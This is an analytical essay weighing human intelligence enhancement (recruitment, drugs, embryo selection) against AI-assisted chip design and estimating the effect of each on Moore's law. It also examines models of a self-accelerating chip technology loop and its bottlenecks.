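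The ninth question had no separate part for chip engineers. But the AI timeline shortened in that question already included Moore's law, since *A5 Math* models computing per dollar as growing exponentially and then levelling off towards a limit. Speeding up the whole timeline therefore sped up chip progress by the full amount.

This is more generous than the evidence on chips allows. The site assumed that nobody duplicates anyone's work, so a million researchers achieve as much in one year as a thousand do in a thousand years. It also assumed that progress never gets harder, which means a β of zero in Jones's equation. After thirty years, a lasting 10% gain then puts the timeline three years ahead, but with a β of 0.2 it puts chips only fourteen months ahead. The site's base of 100,000 researchers is also small. Three chip design firms could have paid for about that many in 2014, so a thousand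 brilliant newcomers a year would be far less noticeable in the chip industry than on the site.

The site's first condition came true quickly, and a whole genome cost about $500 by 2016. The second has not come true, although experts in 2008 expected laboratories to make human eggs and sperm within 5 to 15 years. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first human baby from stem cell-derived gametes be born?* (2019) now expect that birth in December 2033. By the site's rules, that child would start research at the end of 2053.

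### Routes that don't need a new generation

The fastest way for chip companies to get smarter engineers is to recruit people who already exist. A visa takes months, though newcomers may need a few years to learn a fab's machines and routines. If recruitment raised the average engineer's IQ by three points, the earlier calculation gives about 7% more output and an eventual lead of about a year.

Higher pay attracts such people, but it also uses up the research budget. If a company with a fixed budget raises all salaries by 30%, it can afford 23% fewer engineers. Each of the new staff must then achieve 30% more to make up for it, which would take about 12 extra IQ points by the same formula. A company does better to pay a premium only to the people it most wants. A graduate degree takes two to six years and adds skill, but it doesn't produce more people able to do the hardest work.

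Drugs would raise intelligence quickly if they worked. EBSCO's *Cognitive enhancement* concludes that very few enhancement methods of any kind have good evidence, and that ginkgo, a popular memory supplement, has failed in laboratory studies of healthy people. If every engineer took it, even a weak drug that raised ability by a tenth of a standard deviation would add about 3% to research effort and eventually put chips about six months ahead. But a pill that helps someone concentrate for an afternoon may not help them choose better experiments.

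Brain implants let some people with paralysis control a computer or produce speech, but none has made a healthy person more intelligent.

There is solid evidence that better childhood health raises intelligence, but any effect on chips would come much later. Severe iodine deficiency in pregnancy can lower a child's IQ by about ten points. Where it has lowered a whole population's average from 100 to 90, only about 5% of people score above 115. Treatment would raise that to 16% if everyone gained equally. Iodized salt costs very little, but many rich countries already have it, and the children who would benefit also need good schools and a way into the chip industry.

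### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, doctors take a few cells from each embryo and a laboratory reads their DNA. Thousands of genetic variants are each very weakly associated with intelligence. Adding up these associations for the variants an embryo carries gives its polygenic score, and the parents can ask the clinic to implant the highest-scoring embryo first.

Three things determine the average gain over picking an embryo at random:

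gain in IQ points = k × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

R² is the share of the variation in intelligence between people that the score explains. It is halved because siblings have only half as much genetic variance as unrelated people. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. k grows with the number of embryos, because the best of a larger group is usually further above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so going from ten embryos to a hundred multiplies the gain by only about 1.6.

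In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ varied between embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a genetic score that explains half of all variation in IQ. Selecting the best of two embryos would then add about 4 points, the best of ten about 12, and the best of a hundred about 19. They expected significant but probably not drastic effects on society over the next 50 years.

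Later estimates are lower because real genetic scores explain less of the variation in intelligence. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen calculated that common genetic variants could explain about a third of the variation, which limits the gain from choosing among ten embryos to 9 points. The best score available in 2016 would have given about 3 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a large sibling study, in which common variants explained only 14% of the variation, and puts the limit at 6 points. For comparison, it notes that a person's result typically changes by 8 points when they retake a test a month later.

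Few patients have ten healthy embryos to choose from. The median is about five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When Gwern modelled these losses using records from two groups of IVF patients, the gain from the 2016 score fell from 3 points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other.

### What parents can buy

According to Live Science (2026), four American companies sell polygenic embryo selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Not all of them predict intelligence, but Nucleus does, along with height, eye colour and about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

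Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) says Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest, it overstates the benefit about twofold, because parents who don't select would get an average embryo, not the worst one. The expected gain would be about 7 points, and even that requires a score that explains about 19% of the variation. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* says the best scores for cognitive and educational outcomes explain up to 18%, so the projection is optimistic but not absurd.

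The 18% comes from comparing unrelated people. Part of it may reflect upbringing, because parents who pass on variants associated with intelligence may also provide more books and better schools. Embryos from the same couple would share that upbringing, so the score helps choose between them only to the extent that it predicts differences between siblings. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found that prediction weakened considerably within families. If the association were half as strong, the gain would fall from 7 points to 3.5. Herasight reports a drop of only about 12% for its own score, but it keeps the scoring method secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

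With today's best scores and the losses in Gwern's two groups of patients, the realistic gain is about 1 to 1.5 IQ points. Weaker prediction within families would lower that further. Fertility doctors and geneticists quoted in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) urge parents to wait.

Parents also want other things for their children, including good health. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight explains why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* applied Herasight's longevity index to a set of twenty embryos and found that the healthiest could expect an extra 1.66 years of healthy life. A couple who choose that embryo will usually give up some of the gain in intelligence.

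Uptake matters even more than the gain per child. Only 2% to 3% of American births come from IVF, and Gwern expects that share never to exceed about 10%, because he doubts that an ordinary couple would go through IVF just to select an embryo. Surveys cited in *Iterated embryo selection* found that between 13% and 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was about as unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Cost may also limit uptake. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

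### From birth to a better chip

A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 would be ready for a first research job in about 2052. Many researchers do their best work around the age of forty, which this child would reach in 2067. With the industry's usual lag of 10 to 20 years, a new kind of transistor invented then would reach chips between 2077 and 2087.

Even in 2052 the effect would be tiny, because most engineers would have been born before selection began. Suppose engineers work from 25 to 65 and a constant share of each year's births comes from selected embryos. After ten years of graduates, the share of engineers who came from selected embryos would be only a quarter of the share of births. The table uses Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, assuming that each IQ point adds about 2.2% to an engineer's output, as in the earlier calculation for three extra points. It leaves out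 the industry's lag.

| Share of births | Gain per child | Extra research effort after 35 years | Lead in chips after 35 years | Extra research effort after 65 years | Lead in chips after 65 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 points | 0.02% | 6 hours | 0.07% | 2 days |
| 2% | 7 points | 0.08% | 1 day | 0.3% | 12 days |
| 10% | 7 points | 0.4% | 6 days | 1.7% | 2 months |
| 10% | 19 points | 1.3% | 19 days | 5.2% | 6 months |
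| 50% | 7 points | 2.1% | 1 month | 8.3% | 9 months |

The first row is closest to what clinics can do now. Nobody could detect a lead of six hours, or even six days, in the record of Moore's law.

These figures may be too low for two reasons. Selected children would be more likely to become engineers, which might double their share of the workforce. And progress may depend more on a few exceptional people than on the average. If 10% of children gained 7 points, the number in each birth year with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 23%. The rise would be larger if selection didn't also slightly narrow the spread of scores. After ten years of graduates, the workforce would have about 6% more such people, a much larger change than the 0.4% in the table. How much that would help depends on whether chip companies lack such people or lack the machines and test wafers to keep them busy.

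### Larger gains, longer waits

The number of eggs is the main limit on ordinary selection. If laboratories could turn skin cells into eggs, parents could choose among a hundred embryos or more. This is the 19-point case in the table, but it would start later than ordinary selection. If the first child were born at the end of 2033, that child would turn 25 at the end of 2058, and widespread use would probably take years longer.

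Lab-made eggs and sperm would also allow selection over several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?* (Shulman 2009), written for The Uncertain Future, describes this technique, called iterated embryo selection. Laboratories would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them, and keep the embryos with the best scores. They would then make new eggs and sperm from those embryos and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by up to 65 points. Gwern expects the first such embryos to cost between $1 million and $100 million, and thinks the technique may be decades away.

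By the 2.2% rule, someone with 60 extra points would achieve about 3.7 times as much as an ordinary engineer, so if such people made up 1% of the workforce, they would add less than 3% to research effort. But the rule comes from people within the normal range and may be badly wrong for people this far outside it. According to The Uncertain Future's notes for users, selected scientists might be worth 100 or even 1,000 ordinary ones. If each were worth 100, the same 1% would double research effort, which would eventually put chips about ten years ahead. Evidence from living people can't settle which figure is closer to the truth.

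Gene editing could add useful variants that neither parent carries. But each edit would raise intelligence very little, and researchers mostly know which variants are correlated with it, not which ones cause it. Every edit also risks damaging the embryo. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* lists several editing and selection methods that might become feasible within two decades. Someone born through one of them in 2045 would start work in about 2070.

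| Route | Possible gain | Wait for the first abler engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, migration and pay | about 7% more output per three IQ points | months to a few years |
| Training | more skill, by a limited amount | 2–6 years |
| Drugs | small at best so far | a few years, if one works |
| Brain implants | none shown in healthy people | unknown |
| Childhood health | about 10 points where iodine deficiency is severe | about 25 years |
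| Embryo selection with ordinary IVF | about 1 point now, perhaps 7 | about 25 years |
| Embryo selection with lab-made eggs | up to about 19 points | at least 32 years |
| Gene editing | unknown | 25 years after it becomes safe |
| Iterated embryo selection | 65 points or more in theory | probably 40 years or more |

### Would AI get there first?

The obvious objection to the slower routes is that AI will be designing chips long before children selected with polygenic scores can. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. The first of these children was born in mid-2020, so the oldest will be a teenager in the mid-2030s.

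Advocates of enhancement reply that nobody knows when such AI will arrive. If it takes 40 or 50 years, getting enhancement ten years sooner would still produce more capable researchers in time to matter. They mostly want those researchers to make AI safe, and a few hundred exceptional people might be enough for that. Some also hope for much stronger methods than today's embryo selection. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* favours changing a normal human brain over building a simulated one, which it considers more speculative and riskier.

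The reply is a reasonable case for insurance, but the effect on chips would be small. If AI takes another 45 years and 10% of all babies gain 7 points from now on, chips would be about 20 days ahead of where they would otherwise have been when AI arrives. The Uncertain Future's model also includes a delay despite its generous assumptions, since selection can't affect any AI that arrives within 20 years of the first selected births.

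The objection largely doesn't apply to recruitment and migration. An engineer who joins a leading fab in 2027 and takes three years to learn its routines could be raising yields by 2030, before a child conceived in 2027 has started school.

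## What changes when AI does the design work?

AI can already do part of the design work, so chip companies don't have to wait for more capable recruits. Something similar began in the late 1970s, when new methods and software multiplied what one designer could do. The record since then shows how much difference that made to the pace of Moore's law.

### The first jump in designers' output

Until then, most chip designers worked alongside the physicists and engineers who ran the fab, because a good layout depended on the details of one company's process. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, set out to separate the two jobs. Their 1979 textbook on chip design reduced a process to a short list of rules that gave every width and gap as a multiple of one basic length. A designer who followed the rules didn't need to know how the fab worked,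 and could move a layout to a finer process by shrinking the basic length.

Conway tried the method on a class at MIT in 1978. The students' designs shared wafers, which made each design cheap to produce, and the students had prototypes a few weeks after finishing. By late 1979 a dozen universities were using the same service. Fixed rules were also easy for computers to apply. By the end of the 1980s an engineer could describe what a circuit should do in something like a programming language, and software from Synopsys and others would choose the logic gates.

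A chip could hold about 20,000 transistors when Mead and Conway were writing, and Intel's leading processor of 1989 had 1.2 million. If designers had still designed transistors at their 1979 rate, the Intel chip would have taken 60 times as much design work.

Yet Moore's law didn't speed up. New nodes kept arriving about every three years until the early 1990s, and the number of transistors on the most complex chips doubled more slowly than before, as Moore had predicted in 1975. The new methods let designers keep up with the fabs but didn't make the fabs improve faster. New nodes did arrive more often in the 1990s, but by Pillai's figures, most of that speedup came from equipment makers.

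In those figures, the performance Intel gained from doubling a processor's transistors rose from 44% before 1990 to 72% in the 1990s, when automated logic design had spread. Better design tools may explain part of the increase, although Intel's designers also had new ideas about how a processor should organize its work.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an early example of a feedback loop, in which better chips run better chip design tools, which help produce better chips. That loop has run for more than forty years without an explosion. People still did most of the thinking, and the tools sped up only one of the steps between an idea and a working chip. AI could do most of the thinking, but it's less clear that it would speed up the other steps.

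### OpenAI's nine-month chip

In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running trained language models. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The company believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.

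Both figures can be right if the first seven months went to recruiting a team and deciding what to build. But deciding what to build is one of the most valuable things a chip designer does, so 16 months, which is still very fast, is the better measure of the whole job.

OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that its models explored different ways to implement the chip's circuits, shortened the rounds of designing, measuring and checking for errors, and improved the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that the models' help made the circuits for multiplying grids of numbers 10% smaller and another group of arithmetic circuits 8% smaller. If those circuits filled half of the chip, the saving would free about 4.5% of its area, equivalent to about seven weeks of progress at the pace of Moore's law.

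The models then helped to program the finished chip. Within two months, OpenAI's engineers and its coding agent, Codex, had three downloadable language models, including one from OpenAI, running fast on the chip. These models weren't part of the chip's original production plan. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Better code gives the buyer more useful computing for the same money without changing the chip's transistors.

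It's hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI accelerates chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Broadcom, which has turned other companies' designs into silicon for years, did much of the implementation. Jalapeño therefore had more engineers, better engineers and better tools, and no second team designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

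Running the same three language models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at its peak as systems from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests, think Nvidia's newer Rubin generation is a fairer comparison because it uses the same type of memory. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Rubin and about the same per dollar, without a software technique that the Rubin results relied on. Part of its cost advantage comes from Broadcom taking a smaller profit than Nvidia does, rather than from engineering.

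Design was a small part of the schedule.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First hiring | mid-2024 |
| Start of the nine months | about February 2025 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| First working chips | about May 2026 |
| First deployment | due by the end of 2026 |
| Most of the production | planned for late 2027 |

The project spans about 34 months, from February 2025 to late 2027, and design took nine of them. If AI had finished the design instantly, most of the chips would still have arrived 25 months after the start, making the project only 1.36 times as fast. Some of the later work also requires thinking, since engineers have to test the chip, write its software and correct its faults. A revised version of the chip with about 25% better performance per watt was already in the fab in August 2026.

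### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google has used AI in chip design for longer, and outsiders have examined its results more closely. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a program that decides where the large blocks of a chip should go. It treats the job as a game, placing one block at a time and getting a final score based on the length of the wires and how crowded they are. After practising on earlier designs, it could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least as good as one that took human experts months. Google used it for its own AI chips and later named it AlphaChip.

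Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's method and reported in 2023 that older methods often did better. These included a commercial tool from Cadence and simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that help and accepts a few that don't. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software, argued that the original comparisons were too weak to support Google's claims.

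Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on earlier designs, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. *Nature* investigated Google's paper and let it stand, with an addendum from the company in 2024. By then Google was reporting that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks in Google's latest AI chip, with wires 6.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts.

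Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works for Google. It doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best commercial tools, because outsiders can't run those tools on Google's confidential designs. The dispute over AlphaChip's performance doesn't matter much for the pace of Moore's law, because even by Google's figures, it only slightly shortens the wires in part of a chip and saves some weeks on one stage of the design.

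AlphaEvolve, a later Google system that improves computer code by repeatedly rewriting it, made a similarly modest contribution. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming AI chip.

### Design agents in late 2026

The newest tools cover more of the job. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers of design software, all now offer AI agents, largely built on Nvidia's technology. An agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, choosing each one itself. The boldest claim is the title of Design & Reuse's *Cadence Unveils Industry's First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design*. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, describes seven specialized agents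 that can work with a customer's data and models. Synopsys expects to make them generally available by the end of 2026.

The suppliers mean different things by "autonomous", and Downing points out that all the agents still rely on older tools to check their work. An agent might read a failed test report, change the circuit description and rerun the simulator, which is ordinary software, to test whether the change worked.

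This arrangement is a large part of why design suits AI. An agent can try a hundred changes overnight and get a reliable result for each without making a chip. The arrangement also limits how fast the agent can work, because even one that thought instantly would have to wait for the simulator.

Suppliers' announcements aren't enough to establish how much time the agents save. A company could measure this by having two similar teams design the same block, one with agents and one without, and comparing the weeks each takes and the errors left at tape-out. Until someone publishes such a comparison, buyers have to rely on suppliers' claims and on single cases such as Jalapeño.

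### Faster design and better transistors

TSMC makes Jalapeño on N3P, an existing process that Rubin also uses, so whatever the AI contributed, it didn't make the transistors smaller. The same is true of AlphaChip and the design agents, which arrange transistors that other people have worked out how to make.

Better chip design can greatly increase computing per dollar without a new manufacturing process, as Nvidia's Tensor Cores did. But the gains from specialization are limited, and transistor density depends on the manufacturing process, where there is much less evidence that AI has made a difference.

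One of the best studies comes from Lam Research, which makes the machines that etch patterns into chips. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Keren Kanarik and colleagues there described a game in which engineers and computer programs tried to find the right settings for etching a deep, narrow hole. The etching was simulated, and each attempt cost the player imaginary money. The programs were statistical optimizers, which use the results so far to choose the next settings.

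Experienced engineers did best at the start, when the task was to find roughly the right settings among an enormous number. Junior engineers spent about twice as much to get as far. Programs working alone rarely beat the best engineer, but they were much better at the final adjustments. Having an expert make the first attempts and then hand over to a program cost half as much as having the expert work alone.

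This suggests that smarter engineers and better tools could both help, because in each case thinking replaced experiments. But the game covered a single step, and making an advanced chip takes up to 1,400 steps, many of which affect one another. A program also can't simulate the first experiments on a new material if nobody yet knows how the material behaves.

Computers have also sped up the calculation of masks. Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so engineers have to distort the shapes on it to print the right pattern. TSMC has adopted Nvidia software that does these calculations tens of times faster on graphics processors, and Nvidia has added AI to speed them up further. The calculation used to take days or weeks, so doing it faster only slightly shortens the years it takes to develop a process.

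TSMC's 2026 roadmap, which extends to 2029, has density growing by about 6% a year. If the company expected AI to transform process development soon, the roadmap might show faster growth. But companies are careful about what they promise customers, so TSMC may be hoping for more than it has announced.

### The chip technology loop

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) examines what would happen if AI eventually did all the research and design at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, including the work on process technology. The better chips would run more AI researchers, and more capable ones, which would then design still better chips.

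Forethought distinguishes this chip technology loop from two others. In the software loop, AI improves its own programs and training methods on existing chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs. The three loops differ most in how long an improvement takes to produce better AI.

| Loop | What has to happen before AI improves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | train a new model | about 3 months |
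| Chip technology | bring the new technology into fabs and make a stock of chips | many months |
| Chip production | build new fabs | years |

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first. Chip research is more varied, and experienced engineers pass on much of their knowledge without writing it down, so AI companies have little to train their models on. A model's work is also harder to evaluate, since many of the tests need real wafers.

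Forethought's estimate of "many months" fits some kinds of chip research much better than others. A fab can often start making a new Nvidia design right away. But when ASML's engineers improve a machine, the new version has to be built, shipped and installed in a fab before any chips benefit. Advances in materials science can take even longer.

### From 5 to 4

Whether the loop speeds up over time depends on the returns parameter r, the number of times chip technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates r for AI researchers in several steps.

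They start with an r of about 5 for computing per dollar, close to the value for transistor density estimated from past research spending. This figure applies when every research input doubles, including machines and materials, but AI would supply only the thinking. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, doubling it alone has the effect of 0.6 of a doubling of all inputs, and r falls to 3.

Davidson and colleagues then double r to 6. With chips twice as good, a company can run twice as many AI researchers. It can also train a larger model, which makes each researcher more capable. They assume the gain in capability matters at least as much as the gain in numbers, so they count one doubling of chip technology as two doublings of researchers.

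Next they use their judgement to lower r to about 4, because the easiest improvements are made first and r will keep falling. They allow for a further, unspecified reduction because some experts think current chips are nearing fundamental limits, but they still expect r to be comfortably above 1. They put the chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate by itself at "very roughly" 65%, leaving out regulation and other human obstacles. They describe the work as a rough research note.

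To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose AI researchers have done 100 units of research and then do another 100, doubling the total. If r is 1, chips become twice as good and can run twice as many researchers. The next doubling takes 200 units, which twice as many researchers finish in the same time as the previous 100. If r is 2, chips become four times as good, and four times as many researchers finish the 200 units in half the time.

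| r | Improvement in chips | Time for the next doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2-fold | the same |
| 2 | 4-fold | half |
| 4 | 16-fold | one-eighth |

Above 1, each round takes less time than the last, which produces the explosive growth in Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations. Below 1, progress continues, but each round takes longer.

The answer depends heavily on the starting value of r. The historical value of 5 is out of date for density. It now grows so slowly that r for all inputs is about 0.9, if research effort still rises at its old rate. For computing per dollar, r would be about 2.3 if effort has been growing by 15% a year. The table applies the same adjustments to each starting value.

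| Starting point | All inputs | Thinking alone | With more capable AI | After diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Computing per dollar, effort growing 15% a year | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Density on TSMC's roadmap | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 | already included |

Computing per dollar matters more to AI researchers than density does, so the middle row is probably the most relevant. It stays above 1, but would end at about 0.9 without the doubling for more capable AI. Felten's doubt about diminishing returns applies here, because faster chips may increase the number of AI researchers without making them much better at choosing experiments.

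### What if thinking isn't enough?

The step from 5 to 3 relies on the strong, unstated assumption that thinking and equipment are partial substitutes at any scale, so that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of wafers and machines. Forethought acknowledges elsewhere that the two complement each other in research, so AI companies would gain less and less from adding thinking alone.

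Let T be the amount of thinking and K the amount of equipment, both starting at 1. The 60% figure fits either of these formulas for effective research:

smooth substitution: T^0.6 × K^0.4

bottleneck: 1 ÷ (0.6 ÷ T + 0.4 ÷ K)

For small changes the two agree, but they give very different results when AI multiplies thinking and equipment stays the same.

| Increase in thinking | Effective research, smooth substitution | Effective research, bottleneck |
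|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 18-fold | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 100-fold | 15.8 | 2.5 |

With the bottleneck, effective research can never rise more than 2.5-fold, and r for thinking falls as the amount of thinking increases. If r is 5 for all inputs together, r for thinking starts at 3 and falls to 1 by the time thinking has risen sixfold. If better chips also make the researchers more capable, the loop stops accelerating when thinking has risen about 13.5-fold. Either way, AI speeds up chip progress at first, but then a shortage of experiments limits it.

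Nobody has measured which formula fits chips better. The Lam Research game suggests that thinking can replace some experiments, but the number of attempts fell only by half, a much smaller reduction than smooth substitution would require at the bottom of the table.

However, equipment wouldn't stay the same for long, because companies could spend the money from better chips on more machines and test wafers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a model of the whole economy, in which higher output pays for more research and progress in one field helps others. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the research elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

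That simulation relies mainly on software, so it provides little evidence about what the chip loop could do alone. Chipmakers also can't buy lithography machines faster than ASML and its suppliers can build them. Still, the simulation does show that assuming a fixed stock of equipment is too pessimistic over several years.

### Eighteen times more researchers

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers what it would take to increase research effort 18-fold, the rise that Bloom and colleagues found. Training 18 times as many human researchers would take years. But once an AI system is as capable as a human researcher, a company could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by interrupting other work on its computers, or within weeks by installing more computers. If effective computing power for AI grows tenfold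 a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a company that waited about 15 months could run 18 times as many copies for the cost of the original number.

They conclude that AI could boost research far more than rising difficulty slows it down. The argument is strong within its limits, since no chip company has ever been able to increase its research staff 18-fold in a year.

But the 18-fold rise includes spending on machines, materials and test wafers as well as people. Eighteen times as many AI researchers would match the increase in thinking but not in the other inputs. If equipment stays fixed, the formulas above give a 5.7-fold increase in effective research with smooth substitution and a 2.3-fold increase with the bottleneck.

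The new researchers would also all arrive at once and might duplicate each other's work. Forethought suggests that increasing research effort 100-fold within a year would make research about 30 times as fast. On the same curve, an 18-fold increase would make it only about 8.5 times as fast, even if equipment weren't a constraint.

Delays matter too. Without duplication or lags, an 18-fold increase would double density about every 40 days. Density would then have to double at least twice before the first test wafer came out of the fab.

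Genewein and colleagues recognize this problem and limit the argument to the thinking part of research. They note that AIs doing research would still have to run experiments, and that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit. They also suggest that AI trained mainly on human writing may struggle to form new concepts without testing them against the physical world. If they are right, the speed of experiments would limit the speed of hardware research.

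Still, even a modest version of the gain would have a large effect. If effective research rose to 2.3 times its old path and stayed at that multiple, chips would eventually be about 12 years ahead, compared with 1.4 years if engineers became 10% more effective.

### The time round the loop

The threshold at r = 1 comes from equations in which every improvement feeds back immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord instead models a feedback loop that takes time to complete. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every trip takes at least some fixed time, only a limited number of trips can finish before any given date, however large the gain from each.

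Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortens the loop, then settle at a faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near physical limits. So with an r of 4, growth might accelerate for several years and then continue with a shorter doubling time.

If design became instant, each trip on the Jalapeño schedule would still take 25 months. If each new generation also offered three times as much computing per dollar, then as a rough estimate, computing per dollar would double every 16 months, compared with 24 under Moore's law. Companies could do better by shortening the 25 months, but they would have to change how they test, package and produce chips, which AI could also help with.

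Equipment has a much longer generation time. Ord estimates that a loop that involves designing a successor to EUV lithography would take decades. EUV itself took decades to develop, partly because its light source remained too weak for years.

Forethought gives two reasons why the slowest parts of the work needn't hold back the rest. One is that AI would automate the quick parts first, and the resulting progress would help shorten the slow ones. This is plausible, since a more capable AI might find a better light source with far fewer experiments. The other is that the slowest work, such as basic materials science, contributes only a small part of chip progress. This holds for materials science but not for lithography, because Forethought itself lists ASML's research among the larger sources of progress.

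### How far chips can go

Even without delays, physical limits would restrict how much the loop could achieve. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold with current types of technology, and about a million-fold in total before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could conceivably go further.

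At a doubling every two years, a 100-fold improvement takes about 13 years and a million-fold improvement about 40. With an r of 4 and no lags, AI researchers who started out matching the whole industry's present output would achieve the first 100-fold improvement in less than four years. But if each trip round the loop takes 25 months, they would not quite finish a second trip in that time, and two trips would produce a 100-fold improvement only if each made chips ten times as good.

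The other factor of 10,000 would require new kinds of devices. Researchers would have to find materials that work, fabs would need machines to handle them, and designers would need new software and circuits. The FinFET and the gate-all-around transistor changed only the shape of a silicon transistor, and each took more than twenty years to go from first demonstration to volume production.
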